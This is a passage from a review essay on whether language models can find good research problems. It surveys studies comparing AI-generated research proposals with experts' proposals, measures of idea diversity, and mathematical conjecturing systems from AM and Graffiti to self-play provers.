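The role of language models in finding practical problems was also largely unexplored, according to Sabbah and Li (2025) in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*. They expect models to help people consider more ways of framing a problem, since people tend to settle for the first adequate one. They think models would still need human judgement, partly because models have biases and tend to make things up. The paper offers a framework and two illustrative cases, from product development and social innovation, but doesn't test whether people or models are better at finding problems.

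### What a fair comparison needs

People and the model should start with the same amount of help. Csikszentmihalyi argued about this with Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI. Simon pointed out that his computer program, given the right information, could reproduce famous discoveries in minutes, including the elliptical orbits of the planets. He concluded that creativity was just fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that the original scientists had to find the problem by deciding which information mattered, whereas Simon had posed it for the program by supplying both the information and a method for using it.

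The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If an experimenter gives it ten carefully chosen papers and asks what is missing, the experimenter may have done much of the problem finding by choosing the papers. To compare the model with people fairly, the experimenter would either let both search the literature themselves, or give both the same ten papers and claim to test only what they do with them.

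The people should also be active researchers in the field, with a good reason to try hard and enough time. A scientist might need months of reading and failed experiments to find a good problem, so asking for one by the end of the afternoon would test something else. One solution is to let people submit a problem they are seriously planning to work on, but they might be reluctant to give away their best ideas.

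An average can also hide how a model compares with the researchers who are best at finding problems, which may be what a field most needs to know. If 5 of 100 researchers find nearly all of the problems that turn out to matter, a model could match the average researcher and still be no substitute for those five. It would be better to report the whole range of results, including how the model compares with people who have a record of finding good problems.

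A comparison between models and people should ask each side for a single proposal, so that it tests judgement as well as the ability to generate proposals. If a model can submit 500 proposals and a person submits one, the best of the 500 may win even if the model can't identify it. Experts could also rate a random sample of the proposals each side rejected, to check whether the ones it chose were better.

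The judges shouldn't know who wrote each proposal, and the proposals should have a common length and format, since GPT-4's shorter answers in the game-show study could have revealed which were its own. Several experts should rate each proposal, and the results should include how much they agreed. Someone also has to check that each problem is open.

Comparing a model's proposals with people's requires larger samples than most of the human studies used. Suppose the model's proposals are slightly better, so that one would beat a human proposal 58% of the time. A simple comparison would need about 175 independent proposals from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That is more than five times the number of students in the art school study, and 175 answers from the same model may be so similar that they amount to far fewer independent proposals.

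Finally, researchers should choose some of the proposals by lottery and carry them out. If they pursue only those that experts like, nobody will learn whether the experts overlooked good ones. This step is expensive, since testing even 20 proposals from each side means paying for 40 research projects. Researchers should also decide in advance how long to wait for results and what counts as success.

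## Research questions proposed by language models

Two Stanford studies come close to the comparison just described. In the first, experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, competed against a language model at proposing research, and other experts judged the proposals blind. In the second, researchers spent months carrying out some of the proposals, which showed how accurate the judgments had been.

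### Experts against a 2024 model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers to write one proposal each. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving mathematical reasoning, and proposed a new way of prompting a language model. This is "topic only" on the scale of how much people supply, though the topics were narrow. The researchers had ten days and earned $300, with another $1,000 for the five best-rated proposals.

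Their opponent was a research agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models. For each topic, it searched the literature and wrote 4,000 short ideas. A program removed near-duplicates, and the model ranked the rest in a tournament by repeatedly judging which of two ideas was better. When Si and colleagues tested its judgment on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, it identified the accepted one 71% of the time.

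Both sides worked on the same topics and filled in the same template, and a language model then rewrote every proposal in a single style. In a small check, experts did no better than guessing at telling the two sides' proposals apart. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the proposals came from.

Reviewers rated the model's proposals as more novel than the experts', at 5.64 versus 4.84 on a ten-point scale, a result that held in three statistical analyses. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the model and 4.68 for the experts. The model had apparently written better ideas than the ones it picked. When one of the researchers chose 49 ideas from its list by hand, only 17 matched the model's choices, and the average overall score was 5.34.

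Thirty-seven of the experts thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared a model's top-ranked ideas from thousands of attempts with fairly ordinary ideas from people. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty and excitement but almost not at all with feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out.

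### When researchers tried the ideas

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, drawn at random from topics they knew. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the model 24. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

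| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures, by margins that chance would rarely produce. The model's ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference could easily be due to chance. The safe conclusion is that the model's advantage disappeared.

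The main reason seems to be that reviewers tend to assume an untried idea will work. One of the model's proposals, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", worked little better than telling a model to be empathetic. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of proposals had almost entirely overlooked. For six of the model's ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had named the use of native speakers as a possible major contribution. Leaving out those six ideas doesn't change the result, though.

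Part of the fall was probably due to chance. The 24 model ideas that people carried out had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the first study, while the 19 human ideas had scored slightly below the human average. When reviewers agree as little as these did, unusually high scores depend a lot on chance and tend to drop when measured again. The model had led by 1.2 points on expected effectiveness among the ideas carried out, but by only 0.4 in the whole first study. Starting from the smaller lead, the swing against the model is about 1.0 point instead of 1.8, which is still substantial.

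Both studies are now dated as evidence about AI. They tested one model from 2024, on prompting techniques that one person could try out in three months, and current models might do much better or fail in other ways. But the studies still show that asking experts only for their opinions of untried ideas can favour whichever side writes the more promising proposals. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and among the model's ideas, the ones that had most excited reviewers tended to be less exciting afterwards.

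### Comparing proposals with a field's next papers

Carrying out ideas is expensive, so *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether agents that had read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 would propose what the field's researchers published in 2026.

The study covered four areas of computer science: machine learning systems (the software and hardware that models run on), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each area, the researchers collected between 30,000 and 95,000 papers from 2025 or earlier, and the agents could search or cite only those papers. The comparison set was the area's papers from January to August 2026. There were 1,136 of these in automated research and 5,188 in machine learning systems.

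Zhong and colleagues tested six models as agents in each of four set-ups. Each agent had up to 20 steps to search, plan, draft and submit one proposal. In the first set-up, agents knew only which field they were working in, and in the second they also received a topic. In the third, they saw a list of the field's most common tasks and methods. In the fourth, they received a topic and could read proposals from an earlier round. Runs usually produced 300 proposals, but some were much larger, and the total came to more than 90,000.

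The first comparison is between the papers that a proposal cites and those that a 2026 paper cites. If *A* and *B* are the two lists, their overlap is the number of papers on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If a proposal cites 20 works, a paper cites 30, and they have 10 in common, their overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. The program matches every proposal to its closest paper and averages the overlaps to get *a*, then matches every paper to its closest proposal and averages those overlaps to get *b*. The final score is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is high only if both averages are high. A set of proposals that all copied the citations of one famous paper would have a high *a* but a low *b*.

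The second comparison is between ideas. A language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and decides whether any of them match it under each heading. Rare kinds of match count for more. If a share *p* of the human papers match another human paper under a heading, that heading's weight is −log₂ *p*. In machine learning systems, *p* is 0.283 for problems and 0.040 for approaches, which gives weights of about 1.8 and 4.6.

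One of the 2026 papers is about models made up of many specialised parts, called experts. A small device can keep only a few experts in memory, and fetching the others from storage slows the model down. The paper's solution was to retrain the component that selects experts so that it reuses recent ones. One AI proposal used the same idea and matched the paper on problem, motivation, approach and plan. In another proposal, the same AI model left the selection unchanged and suggested using the user's prompt to predict which experts to fetch early. That proposal matched the paper only on problem and motivation.

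Neither score means much by itself, because researchers also differ from one another. Zhong and colleagues used the same calculations to compare each 2026 paper with all the others, and called the result the human level. On average, the agents reached 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas.

### Do agents choose the right problems?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is less in finding the directions a field is working on than in turning them into concrete approaches, but their own results give good reasons to doubt this. If they are right, finding problems is not what limits these systems.

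One study's most direct evidence comes from labelling each document in automated research with the tasks it addresses and the methods it uses. Agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered nearly all the tasks that human researchers worked on, missing only 5.5% of the human total. But these agents could read one another's proposals and had been given topics, so people had already done some of the choosing. Agents told only the field used 36 task labels, compared with 200 in the human papers, and missed half of the human total. They kept returning to a few tasks, such as building benchmarks for agents and finding ways to verify scientific claims.

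The labels are also very broad. "Agent benchmarking" describes an area of work, within which a researcher still has to find a problem. The results for each heading get closer to the question. These are for machine learning systems:

| Share of 2026 papers matched on | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| By Llama 4 Scout, given topics | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
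| By DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given topics | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Llama 4 Scout reached about 35% of the human level on problems and 22% on approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 6% and 3%. Both models did worse on approaches, as Zhong and colleagues say, but they were also far behind humans on problems, even when given topics to start from. The results support the narrower conclusion that agents can spread across a field's broad topics when people assign those topics, but they don't show that agents are good at finding specific problems within them.

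The comparison with the human level also favours people. Each 2026 paper had thousands of others to match, while the agents usually had only 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by generating up to 17 times as many proposals with two of the models, but the scores levelled off well below the human level. Researchers in 2026 could also read one another's work and react to the same events, and this advantage is harder to remove. Two groups that wrote similar papers in July may both have been responding to a model released in March, which no agent limited to 2025 could have known about. Some matching papers will also be from the same group continuing its own project. It would be fairer to compare the agents with experts writing proposals from the 2025 literature alone, who might also fall well short of the human level.

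None of the six models was among the strongest available, and most were small or cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The two that had finished training before 2026 matched more ideas than the other four, at 26% of the human level compared with 14%, so the newer models don't seem to have benefited from any 2026 papers in their training data.

### Originality and the unmatched proposals

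Like any measure based on matches with later papers, the idea score misses a brilliant idea that nobody else had in 2026. Zhong and colleagues recognise this, so they used a blind review to test whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that the field had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal.

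The reviewers gave the proposals 38.5 out of 100 overall, compared with 49.5 for the papers. The largest gap was in expected chance of success, where unmatched proposals scored 46.6, matched proposals 54.2 and the papers about 71. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

The gap between proposals and papers is weak evidence for this. Reviewers read the abstracts, and a published abstract usually reports that the method worked, whereas a proposal can only predict that it will. The abstract about experts and memory, for instance, reports a 26% improvement in reuse. The reviews also weren't very blind, because reviewers identified proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time, and judged 39% of the papers to be AI-generated.

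Comparing matched with unmatched proposals avoids both problems. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost equal, at 39.2 and 37.9, and the difference in expected success is based on only 48 proposals of each kind. Even if most of the ideas were poor, a few excellent ones would be enough to matter, and an average can't rule them out.

The differences between models are a better reason to be cautious about the match scores. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas but received the lowest rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but reviewers gave it 46.9, close to the papers' rating, and rated its contribution above the papers'. Vague proposals may be easier to match. Zhong and colleagues say that a high match doesn't imply high quality, so the 18% is best read as a measure of how well agents anticipate a field, under conditions that no human has faced.

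### Frontier models and 415 experiments

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested much stronger models and carried out every proposal. The study used seven NLP papers from August and September 2026, so recent that there was little follow-up work to copy. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read each paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments per paper. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team, in which two copies drafted proposals, a third criticised them and a fourth made the final selection. One run failed when a provider refused the requests, which left 415 proposals.

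Each proposal had to state a hypothesis and a numerical result that would support it, such as an improvement of more than 5 percentage points. A separate agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, then wrote the code and ran the experiment on a single graphics processor within 45 minutes. All but three experiments produced a result. The experiments cost about $3 to $5 each, including the cost of proposing them, while Si and colleagues paid their researchers more than $2,500 per project. Kanke could therefore afford to test every idea, including those the agents themselves ranked last, but such short experiments can only indicate whether a direction deserves more work.

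Three models then judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was, and two models searched for earlier work that had already answered the question. By these standards, 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) were sound, valuable and new. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. Since the seed papers were weeks old, "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet.

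Reviewing models also judged that 66% of the experiments built on their seed paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. To find the obvious follow-ups, Kanke asked all six models to list ten experiments after reading the paper alone, and 44% of the proposals matched something on these lists. One seed paper, about producing text faster, had an appendix arguing that its method was correct. All four larger models, both alone and as a team, began their proposals with the same check of that argument.

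Such checks cost a few dollars each and might catch a lot of errors, but they require much less problem finding. Only 73 of the 194 good experiments also went beyond the seed paper in a way that the reviewing models considered non-obvious. Those 73 are 18% of everything the agents proposed.

The assignment partly explains why the agents proposed few new directions. Kanke told them to use the paper as inspiration and choose their own questions, but the form they filled in asked how each experiment followed from the paper. An agent with an unrelated idea would have had trouble completing the form. The 45-minute limit also ruled out many experiments that a new direction might need. Nobody gave the agents a problem, but they started with a recent paper and working code, which is more than a topic.

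The models also differed greatly. Of the 140 proposals from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 84 went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, compared with 17 of the 135 from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. This gap appeared for all seven papers and with each of the three reviewing models, which came from different companies. The two GPT models also produced 17 of the 19 proposals that opened a new direction. However, the reviewing models recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments. Differences this large make it risky to generalise from one model to AI systems as a whole. A finding that models mostly propose obvious questions may depend as much on which models were tested as on what AI systems in general can do.

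### How agents judged their own proposals

Before the experiments ran, each agent estimated the probability that the result it had specified would occur. Kanke scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

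The agents scored 0.192. Always forecasting the success rate from the other seed papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict the results. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the seed paper and the proposals, did about equally well. The difference was 0.006 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 in the agents' favour to 0.009 against them. Searching and reading code therefore did not measurably improve the agents' forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of all six models, each working from the paper and proposals alone, gave a slightly better score of 0.179.

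The agents also ranked their five proposals by how worthwhile they were. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that the assessing models valued most, compared with 20% expected by chance. This may not reflect research taste, the ability to judge in advance what is worth pursuing, because the agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them, and always choosing the first one written would have worked about as well. The agents' first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

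Agents usually wrote down the obvious ideas first. The first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of cases, compared with 35% for the fifth. The first experiment also produced the specified result more often, in 47% of cases compared with 29% for the fifth. Favouring experiments that are likely to succeed often means picking those that teach the least, since the result of an informative experiment is hard to predict. However, the agents knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully. They might have given the order more thought with a budget for only one.

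The study's main weakness is that no human assessed any of these experiments. Two of the three models that judged soundness and value were also contestants, and the same two wrote the code. Kanke tested the judges by having another model plant an error in copies of ten experiments. The judges caught eight of the errors and raised no false alarms about the originals, which is reassuring about their assessments of soundness. Novelty is more doubtful because the two models that judged it differed. One found nothing too similar to 93% of the proposals, while the other found nothing too similar to only 72%, although an experiment had to satisfy both to count as new.

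Model judges also tend to approve too readily, and they may rate work higher when other models helped write it. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 research proposals from student teams, about half of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers rated the two groups about equally, but GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to the proposals written with AI. Human experts might therefore accept fewer than 194 of Kanke's experiments. We also can't tell whether 18% is a low rate of non-obvious ideas without proposals from people on the same seven papers. Many researchers would also start with the obvious ideas if asked for five quick follow-ups to a paper.

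### Different models, similar ideas

A language model can produce thousands of research ideas, but this is much less useful if most of them are the same. In their first study, Si and colleagues found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer as the model generated more, and eventually almost stopped appearing.

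Asking several models for research ideas adds some variety, but the ideas are still less varied than human papers. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied 219,655 ideas from five models and five agent designs, covering 155 research areas from cancer treatment to wind power. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart the ideas in each area were. The average distance was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. It was 0.570 between ideas from different models, so switching models closed about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, produced the least varied ideas. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields in which AI ideas were not closer together than human papers.

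The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five papers each agent started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those starting papers. This comparison is a little unfair, since researchers sometimes cite a paper in passing while writing about something else. One design asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved further from their starting points than those of any other design, but they were still less varied than the human papers.

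In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared research ideas from nine language models with the human ideas in 11,683 published papers. They identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each published paper, then gave the models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each model to propose an idea. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were what they call bridges, which justify a project by the need to connect separate methods or bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often set out to explain something, measure it or find out where it fails.

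This preference may come partly from the task. The prompt supplied a handful of abstracts and asked for gaps across the papers, which would tempt anyone to combine them. The original researchers had a whole field to read and chose those papers because they suited an idea they were already developing. Csikszentmihalyi raised the same difficulty about Simon's discovery program. Still, all nine models showed the preference, so a researcher who consulted several would mostly get the same kind of suggestion.

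Similar results exist for everyday writing, but they are easy to exaggerate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended requests, reported an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between the responses of different models. A re-analysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), pointed out that two responses to the same request score about 0.7 even if they contain different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. A score near 0.8 therefore can't establish that the models had the same idea.

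People's responses to the same request also resemble each other because they share a subject, so they provide a useful baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.657 between people's responses across 13 languages, compared with 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. By this measure, switching models recovers about half of the variety lost by asking one model repeatedly instead of asking different people. Some of the remaining gap between models and people could come from a shared writing style, which would also affect Tang and Yang's distances. The identical first proposals in Kanke's study are harder to explain by style, because the models chose the same experiment.

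People can reduce some of the repetition by giving models different starting points. In the automated research part of IdeaTaste, giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents topics raised the number of task labels they used from 36 to 125. Also letting them read one another's proposals raised it to 192, almost as many as in the human papers. But the agents proposed barely more of the ideas that researchers later published.

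## Posing problems in mathematics

Kanke had to run 415 experiments to find out which of the agents' proposals were good. In mathematics, much of this checking takes far less work. A conjecture is an exact statement that someone believes but hasn't proved. A computer can often test it on thousands of cases in seconds, and a single counterexample refutes it. Software such as Lean can check a proof. This makes mathematics the clearest test of problem finding, because once a system can produce statements that are exact and probably true, the main thing left to judge is whether they are interesting.

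It also still takes a person to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended problem and whether the result is new. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof doesn't establish either. Both difficulties have troubled conjecturing programs for about fifty years.

### Conjectures before language models

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described AM, a program that started without a problem to solve. It had 115 basic concepts, such as sets and ordered pairs, and about 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and deciding which ones deserved more time. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM later proposed the Goldbach conjecture. On the scale of how much people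 supply, AM looks like "field only".

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's account of his program AM didn't match the program itself, and that its general rules didn't explain some of the steps behind its best-known discoveries. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's success partly to Lisp, a programming language so close to mathematics that many small edits to short pieces of code happen to produce a meaningful idea. AM made new concepts through such edits. It ran out of good ideas as it moved away from its starting concepts, because its rules suited those concepts best. Besides supplying the 115 starting concepts, Lenat had chosen the rules and the language, and he could steer AM while it ran.

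In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston sent conjectures from his program, Graffiti, to other mathematicians to see whether they wanted to work on them. Graffiti calculated various properties of networks of points joined by links, then generated conjectures that one property never exceeds another.

A small example shows how such a program generates, tests and filters conjectures. Suppose it knows only three networks, which are a triangle, a row of four points, and a star with one central point linked to three others. It wants an upper limit on the average distance, meaning the average number of links between two points. It tries four candidates:

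| | Triangle | Row | Star | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average distance** | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 | |
| Fewest links at any point | 2 | 1 | 1 | False |
| Half the number of points | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Number of points minus one | 2 | 3 | 3 | Discard |
| Size of the largest set of points with no links between them | 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep |

The row and the star both refute the first candidate. The other three hold for every network, but "number of points minus one" always gives a weaker limit than "half the number of points", so it adds nothing. The last candidate stays because it gives the best limit for the triangle, even though it is weak for the star. Under this filter, which Fajtlowicz called Dalmatian, a new conjecture has to improve on the existing ones for at least one known example. When someone finds a counterexample to a conjecture, it joins the list of examples, and later conjectures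 have to hold for it too.

The last candidate is one of Graffiti's real conjectures, and Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Paul Erdős was among the mathematicians who worked on others. Good mathematicians chose to work on these conjectures, which is better evidence of interest than any score. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the properties to compare, and the Dalmatian filter only checks whether a conjecture adds information about the stored examples, so a new bound on something nobody cares about would pass.

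Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, used explicit measures of interestingness. It built new concepts by combining old ones. For example, it counted the divisors of each number and then picked out the numbers divisible by that count. The number 12 qualifies because it has six divisors and is divisible by six. One measure was applicability, the share of known examples that satisfy a concept. Six of the first 20 numbers have this property (1, 2, 8, 9, 12 and 18), so its applicability over those numbers is 30%. Other measures gave higher scores to concepts that took few steps to build, or that sorted the examples in a way no other concept did. The user set the weight of each measure.

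Colton published these "refactorable" numbers as a machine's invention, but Curtis Cooper and Robert Kennedy had already defined them in 1990. HR's measure of novelty couldn't have detected the earlier definition, since it only compared a concept with others that HR had made.

The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues presented in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and *e*. It calculates a long list of continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions) to a few digits, does the same for simple expressions containing the constant, and looks for matches. One of its formulas is

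*e*/(*e* − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

Both sides begin 3.7844. Most early matches are coincidences. If each list has a million entries, there are 10^12 pairs, and about a million would agree to six digits by chance. The program therefore recalculates the matches to many more digits. At 50 digits, the expected number of coincidences is about 10^−38, so any formula that still matches is almost certainly true. This check is very good at removing false formulas, but it doesn't test whether a formula is useful to anyone.

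### Asking language models for problems

These older programs could only combine the concepts their designers had given them. A language model is trained on a large part of the mathematical literature, so it can start from almost any topic. In 2024, Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo tried this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*. They chose a recent topic in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, so that the models would be less likely to repeat conjectures from their training data. The topic was the solubilizer of an element, the set of all elements that combine with it to generate a group with a relatively simple structure.

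Each model read papers on the solubilizer, proposed a conjecture and wrote code to look for counterexamples. One model conjectured that if exactly two primes divide the size of a solubilizer, one of them is 2. Its code found a counterexample in a group of 168 elements, where some solubilizers have 21 elements, and 21 is 3 × 7. The model then received the failed conjecture as something to avoid next time.

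The three models produced 757 conjectures, of which 420 were distinct. The code for 271 of these didn't run, 109 were false, and 40 survived. An author of earlier papers on the solubilizer checked all 420 and found only one in the literature, which was also in the material the model had read. But the topic is young, so it was easy for a conjecture to be new. GPT-4o produced 25 of the 40 surviving conjectures, and many of its conjectures were about size, such as that no solubilizer has exactly 9 or exactly 10 elements. Chuharski and colleagues thought it unlikely that these models would conjecture anything profound.

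Newer models write much better code, so the broken programs are now mainly of historical interest, but the question of value remains. To address it, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, generated 665 research problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. Their agent used GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 and had two parts. A generator wrote a problem and explained why it was good, and an evaluator criticised both until it accepted them. The prompts defined a good problem as one that offers deep insight, connects different fields and is simple to state, with the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture among the examples. The agent worked through 200 research directions, such as finding new minimal surfaces by gluing known ones together, and wrote five problems for each. That would make 1,000 problems, so presumably about a third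 failed the checks.

Chen and Jiang concluded that many of the problems were unknown to experts and worth researching, but "not so exciting". Nothing the agent produced resembled the Poincaré conjecture, though few mathematicians ever pose a problem of that importance. The evidence that the problems were new and worth researching is thin. Chen and Jiang don't report how many experts took part, how many problems each one read, or how many problems "many" was. They also didn't compare the problems with ones from mathematicians, and the experts presumably knew that the problems came from an AI system.

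One of the paper's two sample problems shows how easily a question can look open when part of it isn't. It concerns exotic spheres, which match ordinary spheres continuously but not smoothly. An infinite space that nowhere curves like a saddle has a compact core, called its soul. The problem is to determine which exotic spheres can be the soul of such a space. The supposedly equivalent restatement is whether any of them can be, and how few extra dimensions the larger space needs.

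That version has a short answer, which uses a seven-dimensional exotic sphere that Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found in 1974. The sphere nowhere curves like a saddle, and multiplying it by a straight line gives a space with one extra dimension and that sphere as its soul. The problem also covers twisted versions of this construction, which are harder and may well be open. A specialist could probably turn the problem into a good question in a few minutes. But the evaluator was instructed to look for logical flaws and known answers, and it approved three questions of very different difficulty as if they were one.

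### Why "hard but provable" is not enough

Other systems pose problems to train themselves. In games such as chess, a program can improve by playing against itself, because its opponent gets better at the same rate. OpenAI observed in its early work on formal mathematics that self-play is useful mainly because it provides a curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the learner improves. Mathematics has no opponent, so OpenAI instead used existing problem statements of varying difficulty.

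Later systems generate their own curriculum. Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues introduced in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts with only the axioms of a field such as arithmetic. One language model both proposes statements and guides the search for proofs. Training makes the model more likely to propose statements that are hard for it to prove but still within its ability. As the model improves, statements that used to be hard become easy, so training pushes it to propose harder ones.

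In STP (2025), Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma applied the same idea to Lean on a much larger scale. Their conjecturer starts from an existing theorem, writes a related one, and is rewarded if the prover succeeds in only a small fraction of its attempts. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in a large collection of problems, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method. The problems it posed were useful as training material.

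They needn't be useful for anything else, which is easiest to see from the reward. In a simplified version, the prover makes *n* attempts at a statement and succeeds *k* times, and the conjecturer's reward is

r = 1 − *k*/*n* if *k* is at least 1, and r = 0 if *k* is 0

Suppose the prover makes 16 attempts at each statement. It proves 7 + 5 = 12 every time, so the reward is 0. It never proves the Goldbach conjecture, so that reward is also 0. It proves the exact value of a long, random sum of fractions only once, because it usually makes a slip somewhere, and the reward is 0.94. The pointless sum therefore gets the highest reward of the three. Worse, the reward rules out the statements that would make good open problems for this system, because it is 0 for any statement that the prover can't yet prove.

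Some important results are easy to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. A system that rewards difficulty would give that theorem almost no reward. STP reduces this problem by starting from theorems that people have written, so its conjectures benefit from some human judgement about what is worth stating. Minimo lacks this guidance because it starts from axioms.

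### Measuring what mathematicians find interesting

Difficulty is only one of several proxies for how interesting a problem is. LeanConjecturer, another recent system, discards any statement that a standard automatic tactic can prove, according to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026). That paper instead scores machine-made conjectures by how far their content is from that of known ones. Neither method is very convincing by itself. An automatic tactic can fail to prove a statement just because the statement is messy, and a conjecture may be close to known ones because it imitates them or far from them because it is nonsense.

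*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared such measures with mathematicians' choices. The main data came from Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean. Mathematicians can single out a theorem there by marking it as a main result of its file, including it in a list such as "100 theorems", or giving it a name. Gangloff took pairs of theorems from the same subfield, one singled out and one not, and checked how often each measure ranked the singled-out theorem higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

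The best single measure in the main comparison was the number of layers of earlier results the theorem depends on. It was right in 71% to 73% of pairs, depending on how mathematicians had singled the theorem out. A weighted combination of measures of the statement and proof was right in 78% to 83%. A language model given only the statement reached 76% to 81%, and adding its answer to the combination raised accuracy to between 81% and 87%. Counting how often later theorems used a result did not improve accuracy further, which is encouraging for a system that has to judge a result before anyone has used it.

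The tastes of different groups also had a lot in common. A single set of weights kept at least 91% of the predictive signal for all three kinds of choice. It favoured theorems whose proofs are deep, draw on several subfields, and are long compared with the statement. Taste didn't seem to differ between subfields, although it differed slightly between individual authors. This is much more agreement than the NeurIPS reviewers showed, but the comparison overstates how much mathematicians agree, because lists and libraries are mostly the work of groups, in which personal differences average out.

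A conjecturing system can't use most of this directly. The combination relies heavily on the proof, and an open problem has no proof yet. The language model needs only the statement, but Gangloff found that its advantage on curated lists came from information about which results people teach and treat as landmarks, which doesn't exist for a new conjecture. Every theorem in Mathlib, even those nobody singled out, is there because someone thought it worth writing down in Lean, so telling the famous ones from the useful minor ones is a different task from finding one good conjecture among a thousand worthless ones. Still, the study gives designers a better starting point than a hunch, and the language models it tested dated from 2024.

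### Systems that choose their own next question

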